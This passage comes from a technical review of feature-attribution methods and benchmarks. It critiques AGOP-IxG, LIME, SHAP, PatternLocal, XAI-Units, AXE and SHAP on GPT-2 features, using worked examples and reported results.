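where $g_i$ is the gradient at training row $i$. It drops the directions in which the gradients vary least. Suppose the gradient at the target point is $(1, 0.5)$ and the second feature is noise. If the squared slopes average 1 and 0.04 over the training data, and their signs are unrelated, the adjusted gradient is $(1, 0.02)$. The method therefore plays down any feature the network usually responds to weakly, even at a point where the response is strong.

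### Why LIME goes from first to last

On the linear data, methods that average more have higher recovery rates. Input times gradient uses one gradient, integrated gradients averages 50 along a line, SHAP compares the target with 200 background rows, and LIME fits 1,000 random samples. The true slopes are the same everywhere, so averaging over a wide area keeps them and removes the small irregularities the network learned from noise.

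On the nonlinear data, wide averaging also removes the signal. In products such as $x_1x_2$, each feature's positive and negative effects nearly cancel across LIME's samples. SHAP does better because it uses the feature values of the instance being explained. If the two features are independent and average zero in the background data, SHAP assigns each feature half of $x_1x_2$, which is rarely zero.

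### What the benchmark counts as true

The networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, including rows where random noise had changed the label. To fit those rows, they almost certainly had to use the noise features. The paper attributes the remaining test errors entirely to unavoidable label noise, but by a rough calculation, the unavoidable error for the interaction data is 11% or 12%, while the network's error is 16%.

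Scoring only correct predictions doesn't solve this. The paper leaves out misclassified rows because the network may have used other features to reach a wrong answer, but the same network, with the same irregularities, also produces the correct answers. The objection to the 2018 network test also applies here. Input times gradient puts 30% of its score on noise features, but it computes that score from the network's actual slopes at the input being explained. AGOP-IxG lowers the share to 7% by changing those slopes, so its explanation describes the network less accurately even though it matches the data better.

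A second problem is that the labels don't determine the class scores, because adding the same amount to all three scores never changes which is highest. Suppose the weights on two features are $(1.5, 1)$ for class A, $(1.5, -1)$ for class B and $(1.5, -1.5)$ for class C. The first feature has no effect on any label, but when both features are equally far from their means, the benchmark ranks it as more important for class A. Training on the labels doesn't favor these particular weights, since subtracting the average row gives $(0, 1.5)$ for class A and exactly the same labels.

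The paper's figures suggest that the network did something like this. On the linear data, with one seed, AGOP-IxG kept only two gradient directions. Three independent rows of weights would normally span three directions, but they span two once their average is subtracted from each row.

The highest achievable scores on the nonlinear datasets are also low, assuming the true attribution there uses only the winning class's score, as it does on the linear data. Class A in the sparse dataset depends on only two features, so the true top five must include three features with a true attribution of zero. If the benchmark breaks ties at random, a perfect explanation recovers about 50% of the list for class A and 65% for the other two classes, so SHAP's 51.5% is much better than it looks. The paper's third measure, the rank correlation with the true scores, has a similar limit. A method that gives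 every irrelevant feature a different score can't exceed 0.52 for class A or 0.62 for the others, and SHAP averaged 0.511.

On two real datasets, the paper took the features that each method ranked highest overall, replaced them with their averages, and retrained the network. All five methods did about equally well. AGOP-IxG came last on one dataset and third on the other.

### The Gaussian-process test

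Mohammadi and colleagues also used formulas to define which features were relevant when they tested their exact Shapley algorithm for Gaussian processes. They generated datasets of 1,000 rows with 20 independent, normally distributed features, trained a Gaussian process on each dataset, and explained 500 predictions. They scored each method by the average rank it gave the features in the formula.

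The first formula is

$$x_1^2 - 0.5x_2^2 + \sin(2\pi x_1),$$

for which a perfect average rank is 1.5. The other two each combine four features, so a perfect average is 2.5. The third, for example, is

$$\sin(x_1)e^{x_2} + \cos(x_3x_4)\tanh(\pi x_1x_2) + e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)}\sin(\pi(x_3+x_4)).$$

An appendix adds a fourth dataset, with three relevant features.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared the exact algorithm with LIME, several sampling versions of SHAP, and MAPLE, which fits local linear models. Most of these methods used 1,024 samples, with 100 background rows. They report that the exact algorithm ranked the relevant features best on every dataset, and show the ranks in a chart without printed values.

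The comparison with the other SHAP versions mostly tests estimation error. When the features are independent, as they are here, ordinary SHAP with unlimited background data and no sampling of subsets would give the same scores as the exact algorithm. With 22 features, the exact algorithm took 0.62 seconds, while direct calculation took over 2,600 seconds.

LIME's result depends on whether it bins the features, a setting missing from the description. Without binning, LIME fits one slope to $x_1^2$ across the whole dataset, and the falling and rising halves of the curve nearly cancel. With the default quartile bins, it should find the feature easily, because $x_1^2$ averages 1.86 in the two outer bins and 0.14 in the two inner ones.

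### Suppressor variables

Suppressor variables are unrelated to the outcome, but a model uses them to cancel noise in another feature. Suppose a sensor measures a signal $s$ plus some interference $d$, and a second sensor measures only the interference:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The outcome $s$ and the variable $d$ are independent and standard normal. The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly.

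If $s=1$ and $d=2$, the target point is $(3,2)$ and the output is 1. Every method gives the suppressor some importance:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, baseline at the average | 3 | −2 |
| LIME, default settings, unlimited samples | 2.39 | −1.69 |
| Escape distance for a change of 0.5 in the output | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These scores correctly describe the model, whose output falls by 1 if $x_2$ rises by 1 and $x_1$ stays fixed. But they are misleading about the data, because $x_2$ alone carries no information about $s$.

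The conditional version of SHAP also gives the suppressor, $x_2$, a nonzero score. The expected value of $s$ is 1.5 given only $x_1=3$, and 0 given only $x_2$. The scores are 1.25 for $x_1$ and −0.25 for $x_2$. The score for $x_2$ is negative because adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.

### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduces PatternLocal, a method that tries to remove suppressors from an existing explanation. It works in three steps:

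1. Fit a linear surrogate near the target point with a method such as LIME, and call its weights $w$.
2. Calculate the surrogate's output, $\tilde y = w^\top x$, for real training rows, giving more weight to rows near the target.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with that output:

$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y)}.$$

In the sensor example, $\tilde y = x_1 - x_2 = s$. The covariance of $s$ is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$, so $x_1$ scores 1 and the suppressor $x_2$ scores 0.

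This exact zero requires a wide neighbourhood. If the weights follow a normal curve of width 1 around the target point, they change the covariances, and the scores become 0.67 and −0.33. At width 3, the scores are 0.91 and −0.09. As the width shrinks, the scores become proportional to the surrogate's weights, and the suppressor regains its full relative weight. The paper's proof for a nonlinear example does not account for this because it uses the whole dataset's covariances for the neighbourhood.

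PatternLocal also does not preserve sparsity, so it suits readers who want an explanation of the data rather than of the model. For example, if the model is $f=x_1$ and an unused feature has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, and both features have a variance of 1, PatternLocal gives the unused feature a score of 0.8.

The paper's main tests use images in which T-shaped and L-shaped blocks determine the class. In half of the scenarios, the background noise is spatially smooth, which turns some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat LIME, integrated gradients, plain gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP when the class depended on a combination of two blocks, or when the blocks moved and rotated. But two simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better when the blocks moved and the noise was smooth. Edge detectors don't use the model, so this test largely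 measures how well a method finds the object in the picture.

PatternLocal did less well on brain scans with artificial lesions. In the table, "distance" measures how far the explanation's scores lie from the lesions, and "outside" is the share of the score that falls outside them. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside, all scores | Distance, scores above 0.9 | Outside, scores above 0.9 |
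|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.933 | 0.171 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |
| Gradient-based SHAP | 0.102 | 0.898 | 0.158 | 0.554 |

PatternLocal leads on distance only after all scores below 0.9 are removed, and even then the gradient methods put less of their score outside the lesions. The paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms the other methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong. Each method's settings were also tuned on validation images with known answers, which a user explaining a real model wouldn't have.

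### Taking the answer from the model

One way to avoid the gap between the data and the network is to write the network's weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for a set of small tests, each of which isolates one kind of behaviour. In one test, the weight on a continuous feature depends on a yes-or-no feature. In another, some features add the same amount to every class score, so they don't affect the predicted probabilities. The correct attribution for those features is zero only if the method explains the probability. The gradient of a single class score would be nonzero, and the AGOP-IxG benchmark applies its gradient methods to class scores.

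Lee and colleagues also used the tests to check software and found a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. But hand-built networks are much tidier than trained ones, so passing these tests is only a minimum requirement.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that explanations should not be judged against an answer that stays the same when the model changes. Their method, AXE, takes the features an explanation ranks highest and finds the data points closest to the one being explained on those features alone. The explanation scores well if the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the original point. On one diabetes prediction by a neural network, using four features and five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and gradients 0.4, though a single prediction is little evidence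 of how the methods perform in general.

AXE also has trouble with correlated features. If a model uses only one of two duplicate features, AXE gives the same score to an explanation that names the unused one as to an explanation that names the used one. But AXE was useful against deliberate deception. Rawal and colleagues tested it on ten models that secretly relied on a protected attribute such as race, and it always scored explanations naming that attribute above those naming a decoy. Two measures based on changing the inputs failed in half of their tests.

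Another approach makes the explanation part of the predictor. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a large pretrained model to find training rows similar to the one being predicted, then fits a linear model whose coefficients produce the final prediction. Averaged over tests of whether a method selects the right features, it beat MAPLE by 4.7 points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed features and false discoveries. But the coefficients don't show how a feature affects the choice of similar rows, so a feature with a coefficient of zero could still change the prediction. Sparse coefficients therefore don't guarantee that the method detects the features a prediction depends on.

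In language models, researchers can change an internal feature and measure the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, split the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into 32,768 features and trained small classifiers to predict a sentence's sentiment from them. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient to explain the classifiers. On a neural-network classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated at 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but at most 0.28 with the size of the measured effects of changing the features inside GPT-2. Some of that gap may arise because the methods explained the classifiers and not GPT-2 itself. When the researchers added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones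 with a score of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the score was 0.520. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler possibility is that a deletion turns features off, and SHAP gives them values near zero because most features are also off in the background data it compares against.
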